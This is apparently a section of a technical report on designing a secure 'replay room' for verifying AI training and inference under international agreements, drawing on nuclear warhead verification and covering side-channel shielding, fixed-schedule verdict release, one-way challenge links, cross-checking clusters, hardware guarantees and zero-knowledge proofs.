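The host fears that an unknown side channel in the instrument could reveal the design of a real warhead, and the inspector fears that a hidden function could make it accept a fake one. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe these fears as serious obstacles to using such systems. The two fears are hard to settle together because sealing the instrument to protect the host's data also prevents the inspector from watching the measurement.

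One way to reduce the conflict is to keep secrets out of the instrument's design. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) stresses that the data may be classified while the measurement system is not, so the two sides can share the whole design. They can then test the instrument on objects that aren't secret. Russia demonstrated such an instrument at Sarov in 2009 to a Russian and American audience, in open and secure modes, using plutonium reference materials. British and Norwegian researchers avoided plutonium altogether by using cobalt and sodium sources in a mock bomb.

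Open tests can't rule out a function that starts only when the real object is present, as with the radioactive label that worried the Russian specialists. Careful designs can also leave gaps, as TRIS did. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the original had the device that sorts the gamma rays outside the protected case, and one of its chips held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia finished the improved version in 2011, ten years after the original. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor that keeps the split between red and black sides.

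These improvements have not solved the trust problem. Yan and Glaser found no agreed standards for information barriers, although almost every nuclear-weapon state had experience designing them. Slides from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) describe authenticating and certifying the barriers as "extremely difficult". In 2024, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still listed trust in the measurement system as a major challenge.

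The instruments have also rarely been used outside demonstrations. In the 1990s, American and Russian researchers developed attribute tests partly to confirm that plutonium headed for the Mayak store in Russia came from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms. This left no secret to protect, but inspectors could no longer tell whether the material had come from warheads.

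### A measurement with no secret in it

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret at all. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea in the laboratory. The method uses bubble detectors, small containers of liquid droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics to rig. A simplified inspection runs as follows:

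1. The host and the inspector agree on a number, N, of bubbles that a detector should contain after an exposure with no object in the way.
2. The host privately measures how many bubbles, T, form behind a genuine warhead at each position. It then exposes fresh detectors until each contains N − T bubbles. This is the preload.
3. The host offers several sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead, and one of the warheads is a reference that the inspector trusts.
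4. The two sides expose each warhead to neutrons, which adds its own pattern to the detectors behind it, and then count the bubbles.

If the inspected warhead lets through T′ bubbles' worth of neutrons, the total is

B = (N − T) + T′

For a genuine warhead, T′ equals T and every detector ends at about N. The inspector could have predicted this result beforehand, and so learns nothing about the design.

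The random noise must not contain information either. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The preload contributes a variance of N − T and the inspected warhead contributes T, so the total is N whatever the warhead's design. The rounding errors in a replay lack this property because they depend on the secret numbers.

Random assignment prevents the host from ensuring that a fake warhead is paired with a preload made to fit it. If there are ten items and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a cheating host escapes detection with probability 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10, or 19%. More tests reduce this probability.

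### What a mismatch reveals

Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead, with seven detectors and a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. The method confirmed that the identical arrangement matched the reference without revealing its layout, and could identify objects that differed significantly from the reference. They used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

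Their figures for how much each metal blocks neutrons can be used to estimate roughly what a wrong object reveals. A two-inch aluminium cube lets through about 53% of the neutrons, which produce 635 bubbles, and a steel cube lets through about 31%, which produce 374. If the reference has aluminium in front of a detector and the inspected object has steel, the detector ends at about 930 bubbles instead of 1,191. That difference is much larger than the random noise of about 35 bubbles, so the inspector can see where the objects differ and by how much. An inspector who knows that the inspected object contains steel can work out that the reference contains aluminium.

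The same calculation shows why the host must control what goes into the beam. With no object in the beam, the detector would end at about 1,747 bubbles. The 556 extra bubbles equal the number that the reference blocks, so the inspector could learn the secret. The equivalent mistake in a replay facility would be to let the verifier choose an input and see how the result differs from one that depends on secret data.

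Averaging many tests reveals small differences that noise hides in a single test. If two genuine objects differ by only five bubbles at some position, the difference would reach three times the noise after about 9 × 1,191 / 5², or 430, exposures. Real warheads vary, and *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulates a related method with lower-energy neutrons, says researchers still have to analyse how this variation affects secrecy.

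Philippe and colleagues note another cumulative leak. The host makes every preload from its own measurement of a genuine object, and inspectors who check many objects can learn information from the error in that measurement. The host can reduce the error by taking more images beforehand.

A mismatch therefore reveals more in this scheme than it would behind an information barrier, which would release only a "no". An error log from a replay would have the same weakness. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the risk of leaking information may itself deter hosts from cheating. But an honest host who loads the wrong detector by mistake would leak information too.

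### Encrypting the measurement physically

In 2016 R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed a different scheme in the journal *PNAS*. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs photons of particular energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining photons and re-emits others, which the detectors count. For one isotope, the signal is roughly

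S = c f e^(−aw)

where w is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, f is the amount in the foil, and a and c are constants. The inspector measures S but doesn't know f, and so can't solve for w. If a reference warhead and an inspected warhead give the same signal with the same foil, they probably contain the same amount.

The host has to protect the foil as carefully as an encryption key, because an inspector who measured an object of known composition with the same foil would learn f and could then calculate w. Comparing two different warheads also reveals more than whether they match, because the ratio of their signals depends on the difference between their w values and not on f.

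Another MIT group, led by Areg Danagoulian, later tested a neutron version that encrypts the data with an isotopic filter, according to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*. Hamel's *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (2019) examined a similar approach for the spectra that TRIS uses. Hamel's reason for such methods is that any system that captures a spectrum could leak it, even behind an information barrier.

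Physical encryption helps the host trust the instrument but doesn't settle the inspector's doubts. Peter Marleau told R&D World that the host would have to control the preloading, the detector and the measurement, so the inspector would find the result hard to trust. He and his colleagues worked on an alternative that gives the inspector control. Philippe and colleagues also have to restrict the inspector. They assume the inspector can count bubbles but can't measure how radioactive the neutrons have made the detectors, presumably because that measurement could reveal something about the secret preload.

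### What a replay facility can borrow

The most useful lesson is to release little information and to use separate computers to handle the secret and report the answer. Cankaya wants a similar division, with fast processors for the replay and very simple devices to hash, compare and release results, though each side would rely on its own machines. The two sides can also copy the TRIS rule that anything longer than a short code must cross the barrier before the secrets arrive. Random selection of parts, shared designs and trials on dummy objects should work as well for simple devices in a replay room as they did for warhead instruments.

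The computers that do the replay are harder to inspect. The Russian specialists could study CIVET's one board and still found code they couldn't verify. An H100 GPU contains about 80 billion transistors and runs a lot of proprietary software. Cankaya accepts that the programmable part of his facility will need a larger trusted computing base and have more weak points. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

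Warhead instruments have a fixed task, and the two sides can agree on every line of the program. A replay facility, however, has to run the prover's code, which may be secret, and the verifier may keep changing the screening software. So both sides may be unable to read everything that runs, and a dummy test of one program gives little evidence about the next. A battery also could not replace mains power, since 64 GPUs of that kind draw about 45 kilowatts.

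The zero-knowledge method transfers even less well, because it relies on neutron counts adding up in a detector. A replay ends with a similar step, subtracting the declared weights from the replayed ones, but the training steps before it have to use the real weights. Hiding the comparison would still leave the weights exposed in memory during those training steps.

Warhead inspections would also provide fewer opportunities for leaks than replay. A treaty might cover thousands of weapons, each measured once or a few times, while a replay facility might run millions of checks a day. A leak as small as the error in a host's preload would therefore matter much more at a replay facility.

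## Shielding, filters and fixed timing for the replay room

The TRIS warhead instrument used a steel case, a battery and measurements of fixed length to contain its signals. A replay room has to contain the signals from several racks of computers that need mains power and cooling water. MIRI's May 2026 survey includes a plan for sealing racks of AI hardware, but the plan is meant to stop a prover from hiding work and accepts leaks of a few kilobits per second. A replay room has to guard against the verifier's machines, so the same defences have to work much better.

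### How much each path could carry

For each path, the table gives the highest rate that MIRI found in the literature or estimated, and the defence that MIRI proposes. Every 10 decibels (dB) of attenuation cuts a signal's power to a tenth.

| Path | Highest rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second at very close range, 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming |
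| Ultrasound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 metres, 180 at 6 metres | Metal panels (about 88 dB each), bends in air ducts (15–25 dB each) |
| Vibration in solids | 17 megabits per second through 63.5 mm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 megabits per second across a steel-water-steel barrier | Letting the water fall through air |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | About 1.5 megabits per second (estimate) | Grounding the water to the enclosure |
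| Power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters, jamming |
| Magnetic fields | 100 bits per second through 1 mm of aluminium, 40 through a Faraday cage | None, because the rate is so low |

Most of the high rates come from purpose-built transmitters that an inspector could find. The record rate through steel, for example, required ultrasonic devices attached with gel to a clean, flat surface. Radio and power cables are more worrying because software alone can use them, so a verifier's machine could pass a perfect hardware inspection and still transmit. BitJabber, a program that Zhan and colleagues presented in 2020, varies how a computer uses its ordinary memory chips, which shifts the frequency of the radio waves they emit. It switches among eight frequencies to send three bits at a time. Another program sent one kilobit per second through a power line by varying the load on the processor.

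### Metal enclosures

At 800 megahertz, one of the frequencies BitJabber used, a radio wave loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of mild steel it passes through, so practically nothing gets through a one-millimetre sheet. Radio escapes through door seams, air vents and cable holes instead. MIRI would run cables, water and air through ducts with at least two right-angled bends and put honeycomb mesh over openings. The raw steel for an enclosure around eight racks would cost only $310 to $445. Most of the enclosure's price is fabrication.

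Some existing enclosures meet the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification. Tests indicate that they attenuate radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. MIRI warns that AI racks need strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres, all of which make the standard harder to meet. For whole data centers, it proposes cheaper enclosures combined with jamming.

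The weight signal in the Kraken experiment came from the GPU's clock at about 2.6 gigahertz, well within the specification's frequency range. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leak at a distance without changing the computation. An attenuation of 100 dB could multiply the number of traces an attacker needs by up to ten billion, from 2 million to 2 × 10¹⁶. The increase would be smaller if most of the noise came from the GPU, because the shielding weakens that noise along with the signal.

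A centimetre of copper stops magnetic fields at 100 kilohertz but has almost no effect below 200 hertz. Researchers varied the load on a processor's cores to send 40 bits per second out of a Faraday cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. MIRI can ignore such channels because nobody could run a hidden AI service over them, but in a replay room 40 bits per second would carry a page of training settings in ten minutes. Distance helps more than copper against these slow fields, because the field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance. At 15 metres the signal would have a millionth of the power it has at 1.5 metres, so an empty, guarded strip around the room is a useful defence.

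### Power cables and cooling water

The 24 cables of a three-rack room could carry up to 1.6 megabits per second through the gap that power filters leave at low frequencies, as calculated earlier. Filters for secure buildings are also scarce. Cankaya describes them as products made in small numbers and assembled and tested mostly by hand, which is a serious obstacle for thousands of racks but not for three.

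The prover could hide slow changes in power draw with heaters that make up the difference between what the racks use and a fixed total. If the racks draw between 100 and 400 kilowatts, the heaters would use at most 300 kilowatts, which costs about $700 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the heaters share the racks' cooling system, the temperature of the outgoing water also stays nearly constant. The match would be imperfect, and an error of 0.1% of the total would still leave a ripple of 400 watts. Heaters would work best against slow changes, such as the end of loading and the start of training, and filters against fast ones.

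MIRI suggests passing the cooling water through a transparent tank inside the enclosure, where it falls through air. The air gap interrupts vibrations and any cable hidden in the pipe. Grounding the water drains off electrical signals. The estimate in the table assumes a 10-millivolt signal in a two-metre column of ordinary coolant, and the rate would be lower in very pure water. MIRI calls the estimate an order-of-magnitude figure that nobody has independently verified.

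Sound can also leak information by accident. In 2013, researchers including the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out encryption keys from the faint noise computers made while using the keys. Metal panels and bent air ducts should weaken such noise as well as deliberate ultrasound.

### Jamming and listening

A jammer masks a hidden signal with noise, but the noise would normally mask it from the guards' sensors too. Electronic warfare offers two solutions. The guards can switch the jammer off briefly at times the sender cannot predict, or they can give the sensor an exact copy of the noise to subtract. Experimenters using ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of a jammer's noise by subtraction, leaving about 1/8,000 of its power.

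To stay hidden, a sender must then keep its signal near that remainder, while an eavesdropper without the copy receives the full noise. In a power cable with a 10-kilohertz gap, this limits the sender to about two bits per second. MIRI estimates tens of bits per second per cable. At 30 bits per second, 24 cables would leak 62 megabits a day, so a replay room should have as few cables as possible, ideally a single feed to a transformer inside the enclosure.

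Jamming alone is much less effective against radio. Even with noise the same 39 dB above the signal, a hidden transmission over a band of one gigahertz could still carry about 180 kilobits per second. An enclosure helps, but less so if the jammer is inside it, because the wall then weakens the noise as much as the signal. The jammer would work better in the gap between two walls, because the inner wall weakens the signal before it reaches the noise.

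No one has shown that the whole combination works. Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration of this kind of jamming, against each type of side channel, as an open task. In MIRI's plan the verifier installs the jammers and sensors, but in a replay room the prover would have to install them, near machines that the verifier relies on. The verifier may have secret screening programs on those machines and would not want the prover to record their signals. Cankaya's rule that the verifier's sensors send out nothing except an alarm could also apply to the prover's sensors.

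### Why a kilobit per second is too much

One kilobit per second adds up to 86.4 megabits, or 10.8 megabytes, in a day. That would carry any one of the following:

- 3,600 pages of training settings
- about 635 conversations of 8,000 tokens each
- a ninth of the 100 million 8-bit numbers that a developer might have changed in a public model

The full weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost 18 years to leak. MIRI's tolerance would therefore protect a large model's weights in a replay room, but almost nothing else.

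MIRI also relies on deterrence. A prover who hides work has to keep its channel open for months and loses everything the first time an inspector finds it. A verifier may need its channel for only a few seconds. Getting caught would also put the agreement at risk, but the verifier would keep whatever it had already learned.

A stricter target could be based on the verdicts. If the two sides accept 3,000 pass or fail answers a year, they already accept a leak of about 8 bits a day. Limiting physical leaks to the same amount means a rate about ten million times lower than one kilobit per second. For a weak signal, that takes 70 dB more than MIRI's requirement.

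Whether a room can reach this depends on how strong a hidden transmitter could be. At room temperature, even an ideal receiver needs at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The table applies this limit to a one-milliwatt transmitter, about as strong as a weak Bluetooth device, hidden in the verifier's machine. It assumes an antenna one metre away catches a thousandth of the power that escapes.

| Defences | Most that the transmitter could send |
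|---|---|
| One 100 dB enclosure, antenna 1 metre away | 36 kilobits per second |
| The same, with the antenna 100 metres away | 310,000 bits a day |
| Also sensors inside that would notice anything above a microwatt | 310 bits a day |
| Also a second enclosure that adds 20 dB | 3 bits a day |

Even an enclosure that meets the NSA's specification would not be enough by itself against a deliberate transmitter, but several ordinary measures together might be. An eavesdropper with a dish antenna several metres wide could catch perhaps a thousand times more signal, in which case the second enclosure would have to add 50 dB of attenuation. The table covers only radio. Power cables and slow magnetic fields need their own defences, and there is much less evidence that those defences can limit leakage to a few bits a day.

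### What a small room can afford

MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks themselves at $4 million each. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what power filters would cost in mass production. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. If the cost scales with the number of racks, parts for three racks would cost $13,000 to $56,000.

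The prover could spend a hundred times as much on a replay room, up to $5.6 million, and the protection would still cost less than half as much as the $12 million of computers inside it. The room serves a data center whose 200,000 processors fill about 2,800 racks of the same kind. Those racks cost $11 billion, so $5.6 million is 0.05% of the total. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a small company with one modest cluster, the same room would cost a much larger share.

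With that budget the prover could use the strictest enclosures, hand-built filters and a wide guarded margin. It could also make sure no part ever leaves the room. MIRI counts people carrying things in and out as a channel, and this channel is by far the fastest. A two-terabyte drive in someone's pocket holds as much data as a one-kilobit-per-second channel would leak in 500 years. In a data center, broken parts go out for repair every day, but in a three-rack room the guards could destroy them.

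MIRI recommends that the parties build a prototype and let experts attack it before anyone trusts the replay room's defences. Part of this testing is simple for the enclosure. Inspectors can switch on a strong radio source inside, measure what reaches the outside, and repeat the test each time someone has opened the door.

### Releasing answers on a fixed schedule

An enclosure can't hide how long a replay took if the verdict comes out as soon as the replay ends. As shown earlier, the duration alone could place a model's size within a factor of 1.7. The simplest remedy is to hold every verdict until a set time. Cankaya notes that the room has no customers waiting for quick answers. In Shavit's example, the aim is to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, so a one-day delay would matter little to the verifier.

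The facility could hide how long each check takes in two ways. It could stretch every check to the same length, such as one hour, but if a typical check takes 20 minutes, the machines would be idle two-thirds of the time. Or it could start each check as soon as the previous one ends and release a whole day's verdicts together at noon, which wastes no computing time.

Batches need a fixed size and order. On a data center's network link, a sender can hide information in the number of packets in each batch and in their order. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a fixed number of packets for each connection and a set order for the connections. The same applies to verdicts. If a batch of 250 verdicts could come out in any order, the order could carry up to 1,636 bits, over six times as much as the verdicts themselves. The facility should list the verdicts in the order of the challenges.

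Cankaya also mentions random release times, but these protect less well when checks are similar. A random delay of up to an hour has a standard deviation of about 17 minutes. Averaging over 300 checks of the same size reduces the uncertainty to one minute, so the verifier can estimate the duration again.

A verifier's machine could slow down on purpose and miss the replay deadline. The prover knows its own workload and can time the segment on identical machines beforehand, so the two sides could set a generous limit and count any overrun as a fault. To counter a prover's faked breakdowns, Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding artificial failures that look exactly like real ones from outside. In a replay room, cancelling 1% of checks at random would make a message hidden in faults harder to read, but also make a real attack harder to notice.

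The prover's equipment has to control the release, or else the verifier's machine could shift the moment slightly to send a signal.

### Masking and shuffling the computation

The measures described so far keep a signal from getting out. Cryptographers also change the computation so that the signal carries less information about the secret. Mohammadi and colleagues survey these techniques for AI chips.

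Masking splits each secret number into random parts. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the chip generates a random number r and calculates (w − r)x and rx separately. Neither product reveals w on its own, so correlating the power draw with guesses at w finds nothing. The chip must also keep the two results separate in later steps. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but in a noisy signal this takes roughly the square of the number of traces needed without masking.

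Mohammadi and colleagues report the overhead as longer running times and a moderate increase in power, without percentages for GPUs. Horvath and colleagues recommend masking and shuffling against probes close to the chip, but also give no overhead figures. Masking turns every multiplication by a weight into two, which sets a lower bound on its overhead. The steps between the multiplications, such as the softmax function that language models use to weigh words against each other, are harder to split and would add more overhead.

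Masking also works poorly with the 16-bit numbers that language models use. If the weight w is 0.001 and the random mask r is 1, then r − w is 0.999, which the format rounds to 1, so the weight is lost. The masked accelerator that Mohammadi and colleagues describe avoids this by using fixed-point arithmetic. A GPU would need to use integers or longer numbers for masking, and its results would no longer match the prover's original rounding.

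Shuffling has the chip perform operations in random order. If a given weight can come up at any of 1,000 moments, an attacker who looks at one moment needs about a million times as many traces as without shuffling. Adding up the signal over all 1,000 moments reduces that to about 1,000 times as many. GPUs have a small natural version of shuffling, because they don't always schedule a group of threads in the same clock cycle. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues recovered the signal by averaging over three to five cycles.

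A replay facility could shuffle the order in which it calculates the separate outputs of a layer without changing any result. Shuffling the additions within one output, however, changes the rounding and could make an exact replay fail. Mohammadi and colleagues list lower throughput and higher power use as drawbacks of shuffling.

Two other techniques are less practical. Balanced logic, in which the same number of bits switches in every operation, would require new chips. Dummy operations take a lot of computing time and may not hide much, since the Energon classifier still worked when a second program was running on the same GPU.

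Masking and shuffling protect the prover only against accidental signals from an honest machine. They do not help when the verifier supplied the machine and it receives the weights in the clear, because such a machine can be built to signal anything. An enclosure weakens both accidental and deliberate signals, and it costs less. Masking would at least halve the number of checks a room can do, so keeping up would take a second set of three racks at $12 million, more than twice the $5.6 million suggested above for physical protection.

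## Limiting what the replay room may report

Walls and filters can contain a computer's stray signals, but the room also needs an official channel for sending out its answer, which a hostile machine inside can try to misuse. Cankaya's 2026 proposal for an auditing environment is the most detailed plan for controlling this channel. Each side repeats the work on its own computers, so the two sides don't have to agree on one trustworthy chip. Glass fibres give both sides a copy of whatever leaves, and nothing goes out until the results match. The design has not yet been built. Others would prefer one shared cluster, chips that certify their own behaviour, or mathematical proofs.

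### Recording traffic as hashes

A check depends on records made long before anyone issues a challenge. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that makes these records from traffic on the cables between a data center and the outside world. It sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles customers' prompts and the model's replies as plain text. A hash processor that the verifier relies on turns each group of network packets into a 256-bit hash, and only the hashes go to the verifier.

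The prover has two protections against this processor. A splitter, which divides the light in a fibre between two fibres, gives the prover a copy of every hash to compare with hashes it calculates from its own record of the traffic. The hashes then pass through a re-timer that the prover controls, which resends them at its own pace and so removes any message hidden in the gaps between them or in the light itself. The verifier has a splitter after the re-timer to check that the prover changed nothing. The device sends no timestamps, because a hostile processor could hide data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

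A copy reveals a leak only after it has happened, and a single false hash can carry 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. The re-timer already stores the hashes briefly, so the prover could have it hold each one until the prover's own calculation gives the same result. This would stop a false hash before it leaks.

Correct hashes can leak information too, because a verifier can guess a text, hash it and compare the results. Chat services often send each token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of standard formatting. A hash of one such message has only about 200,000 possible inputs, so a lookup table reveals every token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If each position in a text has 1,000 plausible tokens, this is enough to find any text of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a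 message, or hashing 100 packets together.

Ten tokens may be too few. A thousand equally likely candidates per token is about 10 bits of uncertainty, but a good language model can often reduce this to much less. At 3 bits per token, ten tokens have about a billion likely versions, which the chip could hash in a few microseconds once it had the list. A hundred tokens would have about 2³⁰⁰ likely versions. Unpredictable details in the messages, such as serial numbers, also make guessing harder, but hashing 100 packets together is the safer choice.

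If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the verifier can also count the hashes to tell how busy the data center is, unless the device fills quiet periods with dummy packets. The prover also has to keep the original traffic for as long as the verifier may challenge it. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate this traffic at no more than 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives that would cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the price of such a data center, but an archive of a year of customers' conversations would be an attractive target.

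### A one-way link for challenges

The verifier sends its challenge, a list of hashes, into the room through a fibre. An ordinary network connection carries data both ways, so a computer inside could hide secrets in its replies. Cankaya therefore wants a link with a laser only at the outside end and a light sensor only at the inside end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The prover uses splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for any light travelling back.

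The link relies on both sides being able to inspect these parts, which is realistic because they contain no logic. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

Messages sent into the room can still help a hostile machine. A challenge that picks one hash out of a billion carries about 30 bits, enough to tell the verifier's computer what to search for. The two sides could avoid this by choosing records with a joint coin flip, which Cankaya and colleagues use to fill in free fields in network packets. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and a device combines them. The result is random as long as one side chose honestly. But the verifier then couldn't pick out records it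 finds suspicious.

A verifier needs to know roughly what each hash covers so that it can aim its challenges. The prover can label the hashes, for example by marking a range as one reply to a customer. These labels show the mix of work in the data center, such as how many replies and file downloads it handled. Without labels, the verifier has to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain whole files, which brings more plain text into the room.

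### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya wants at least three small clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters feed the same records to all of them. Each cluster hashes the records, compares the hashes with the challenge, repeats the work and screens the result for violations. If all the clusters reach the same answer, the room releases it. Otherwise, it releases nothing and an investigation begins.

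This stops the verifier's computer from hiding a message in the verdict, because the other two computers would not produce the same message. The verifier's computer can still cause a disagreement, which is the deliberate fault described earlier.

Two computers would be enough to block hidden messages, but a third shows which one is wrong when they disagree. If each computer breaks down in one check in 1,000, about nine of 3,000 checks will stall. Without knowing whose computer failed, the two sides would have to tolerate about 17 stalls to keep the risk of a false accusation near 0.5%, and a hostile machine could use those stalls to send about 148 bits. The third computer lets them limit each one to the eight faults, or 77 bits, calculated earlier.

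The room could also release whatever answer two of the three computers give. No single machine could then block an answer, but the third party could side with the prover to pass a false record. If all three must agree, neither side has to trust the third party.

Agreement among the three computers shows only that they ran the same program correctly. Cross-checking therefore does not protect against a hostile screening program, so the prover still has to approve each program. The computers also have to calculate in exactly the same way. If they round differently, an error near the threshold of a tolerance test can pass on one machine and fail on another, and the disagreement looks like a fault.

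### Separating the fast chip from the comparison

Accelerators are too complex for anyone to check completely, so Cankaya divides each party's cluster into two parts. The executor is the accelerator that repeats the work, and the instructor is a small device that compares the results and handles the output. The instructor could be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture.

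The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a calculation but withholds the declared result, so a compromised accelerator can't return the expected answer without doing the work. The division also limits leaks, since anything the accelerator sends through the official exit has to pass through a device simple enough to examine. In TrustGuard, an earlier system that works on a similar principle, the part that checks the processor's output is 3,543 lines of hardware code.

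The method needs a result that the accelerator can't access. When a facility checks text by passing all of it through the model at once, the declared words are inputs, so the prover also has to commit to something else, such as the activations behind one of the words. Training is easier because the next checkpoint is not an input. The accelerator might still have kept it from an earlier check, so someone has to clear its memory. One way is to fill the memory with random data and ask for random parts of it back. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, and hours if they have built-in drives.

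Neither device stops an accelerator from signalling by radio or through the power cable. The verifier's executor holds the weights and data unencrypted, so the room still needs all the shielding described in the previous section.

### Sending out the verdict

Even a correct verdict can carry a hidden message in its exact timing or in small changes to the light. Cankaya has the prover's own transceivers convert the verdict to an electrical signal and resend it as new light. This removes anything hidden in the original light, and the transceivers can follow the fixed schedule described in the previous section. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's computer, which compares it with the verdict it sent to check that the prover hasn't changed it.

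If that computer finds a difference, it needs a way to tell the verifier, and an alarm line is another path for information to leave the room. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem for his network taps, and the room has the same problem. A digital signature on each verdict would help, because the prover couldn't forge it.

Many common signature schemes use a random number that the signer picks, and anyone who knows the signing key can recover that number from the signature. The verifier knows the key because it owns the computer that signs the verdicts. The computer could hide 256 secret bits in every signature, so 3,000 signed verdicts could carry 96 kilobytes, compared with 375 bytes for the verdicts alone. The facility should use a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, so that the prover can confirm that nothing is hidden in the signature.

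A "fail" report needs a fixed format for the same reason. Cankaya suggests that after a violation the room could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If a challenge covers 1,000 hashes, a report that names one carries about 10 bits, but a report that can name any subset can carry 1,000 bits. The screening program should therefore name only one hash, or a fixed number.

### One shared cluster

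Shavit, Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues all propose the single cluster described at the start. The verifier can trust the result, and the prover relies on limits to what information can leave the cluster.

A single cluster needs a third of the hardware of Cankaya's three, holds one copy of each secret, and leaves no disagreements between machines to explain. One site could also serve many data centers, which would justify better guards and shielding, but the prover would then have to move its secrets there securely.

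In a shared cluster, nobody recomputes the verdict on a computer the prover trusts. The prover can limit the length and timing of the answer, but it can't tell whether a "fail" is a real result or a leaked secret bit. It has to rely on inspecting the machines, and warhead inspectors never found a convincing way to do that. Cankaya quotes a review of warhead inspection work that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A shared cluster is therefore a reasonable choice for a company and its regulator but a poor one for rival states.

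### Hardware that certifies itself

Special hardware on the prover's own chips could check whether work follows the agreed rules, which would avoid copying secrets into another room. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one version, called flexHEG. A Guarantee Processor on or near each AI chip would monitor the work and confirm that it complies, and a Secure Enclosure would show whether anyone had tampered with the hardware. For agreements about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip if someone broke in.

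Petrie and Aarne argue that there may be no inspector whom all countries would trust to look deeply into their AI programs, so an automatic check should replace the inspector. AI chips are a natural place for it, because developers need many of them and few companies make them. The design would be open source so that experts from any country could look for backdoors, and the rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance.

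Both sides would have to trust the same processor, which Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which reviewed ways to verify chip manufacturing and concluded that no single method is enough against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can repair a tampered chip after installation. Cankaya and colleagues add that governments are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

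Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready by 2027, but they estimate that chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Add-on parts, such as a modified network card, would be faster to deploy but easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Researchers have used existing confidential-computing hardware to control what a system discloses. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system for services that handle private prompts. Before any user data leaves the protected area, CORDE records its exact content, its recipient and the reason for sending it in a log that the user can read. On a benchmark of AI agents that often call outside services, the logging slowed tasks by 0.44%.

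The log makes a disclosure visible but does not limit its size. It also requires trusting the hardware maker. Shiina and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels from their threat model, and the attacks on encrypted memory described earlier show that a party with physical access can defeat some of this hardware. A replay room can get a similar record from Cankaya's splitters without trusting a chip.

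### Zero-knowledge proofs

With zero-knowledge proofs, none of the verifier's hardware would handle the weights or data at the replay stage, because the prover computes the proofs on its own machines.

Zero-knowledge proofs may already be practical for checking a finished model of moderate size. zkLLM, a 2024 system, proves one pass in 803 seconds. At $2 per GPU-hour, 3,000 such proofs would cost about $1,300. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU data center, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work was false.

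These figures are for a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times as large would cost ten times as much per proof, because zkLLM's costs grew with roughly the square root of the model's size. Nobody has confirmed this for a model that large. The proof covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers, and that version's predictions differ slightly from the original's.

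Training is much harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, compared existing systems in June 2026 and found none that handled a model with more than 13 billion weights. VeriLoRA came closest to proving training, but it took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning and worked only for a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues had estimated that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

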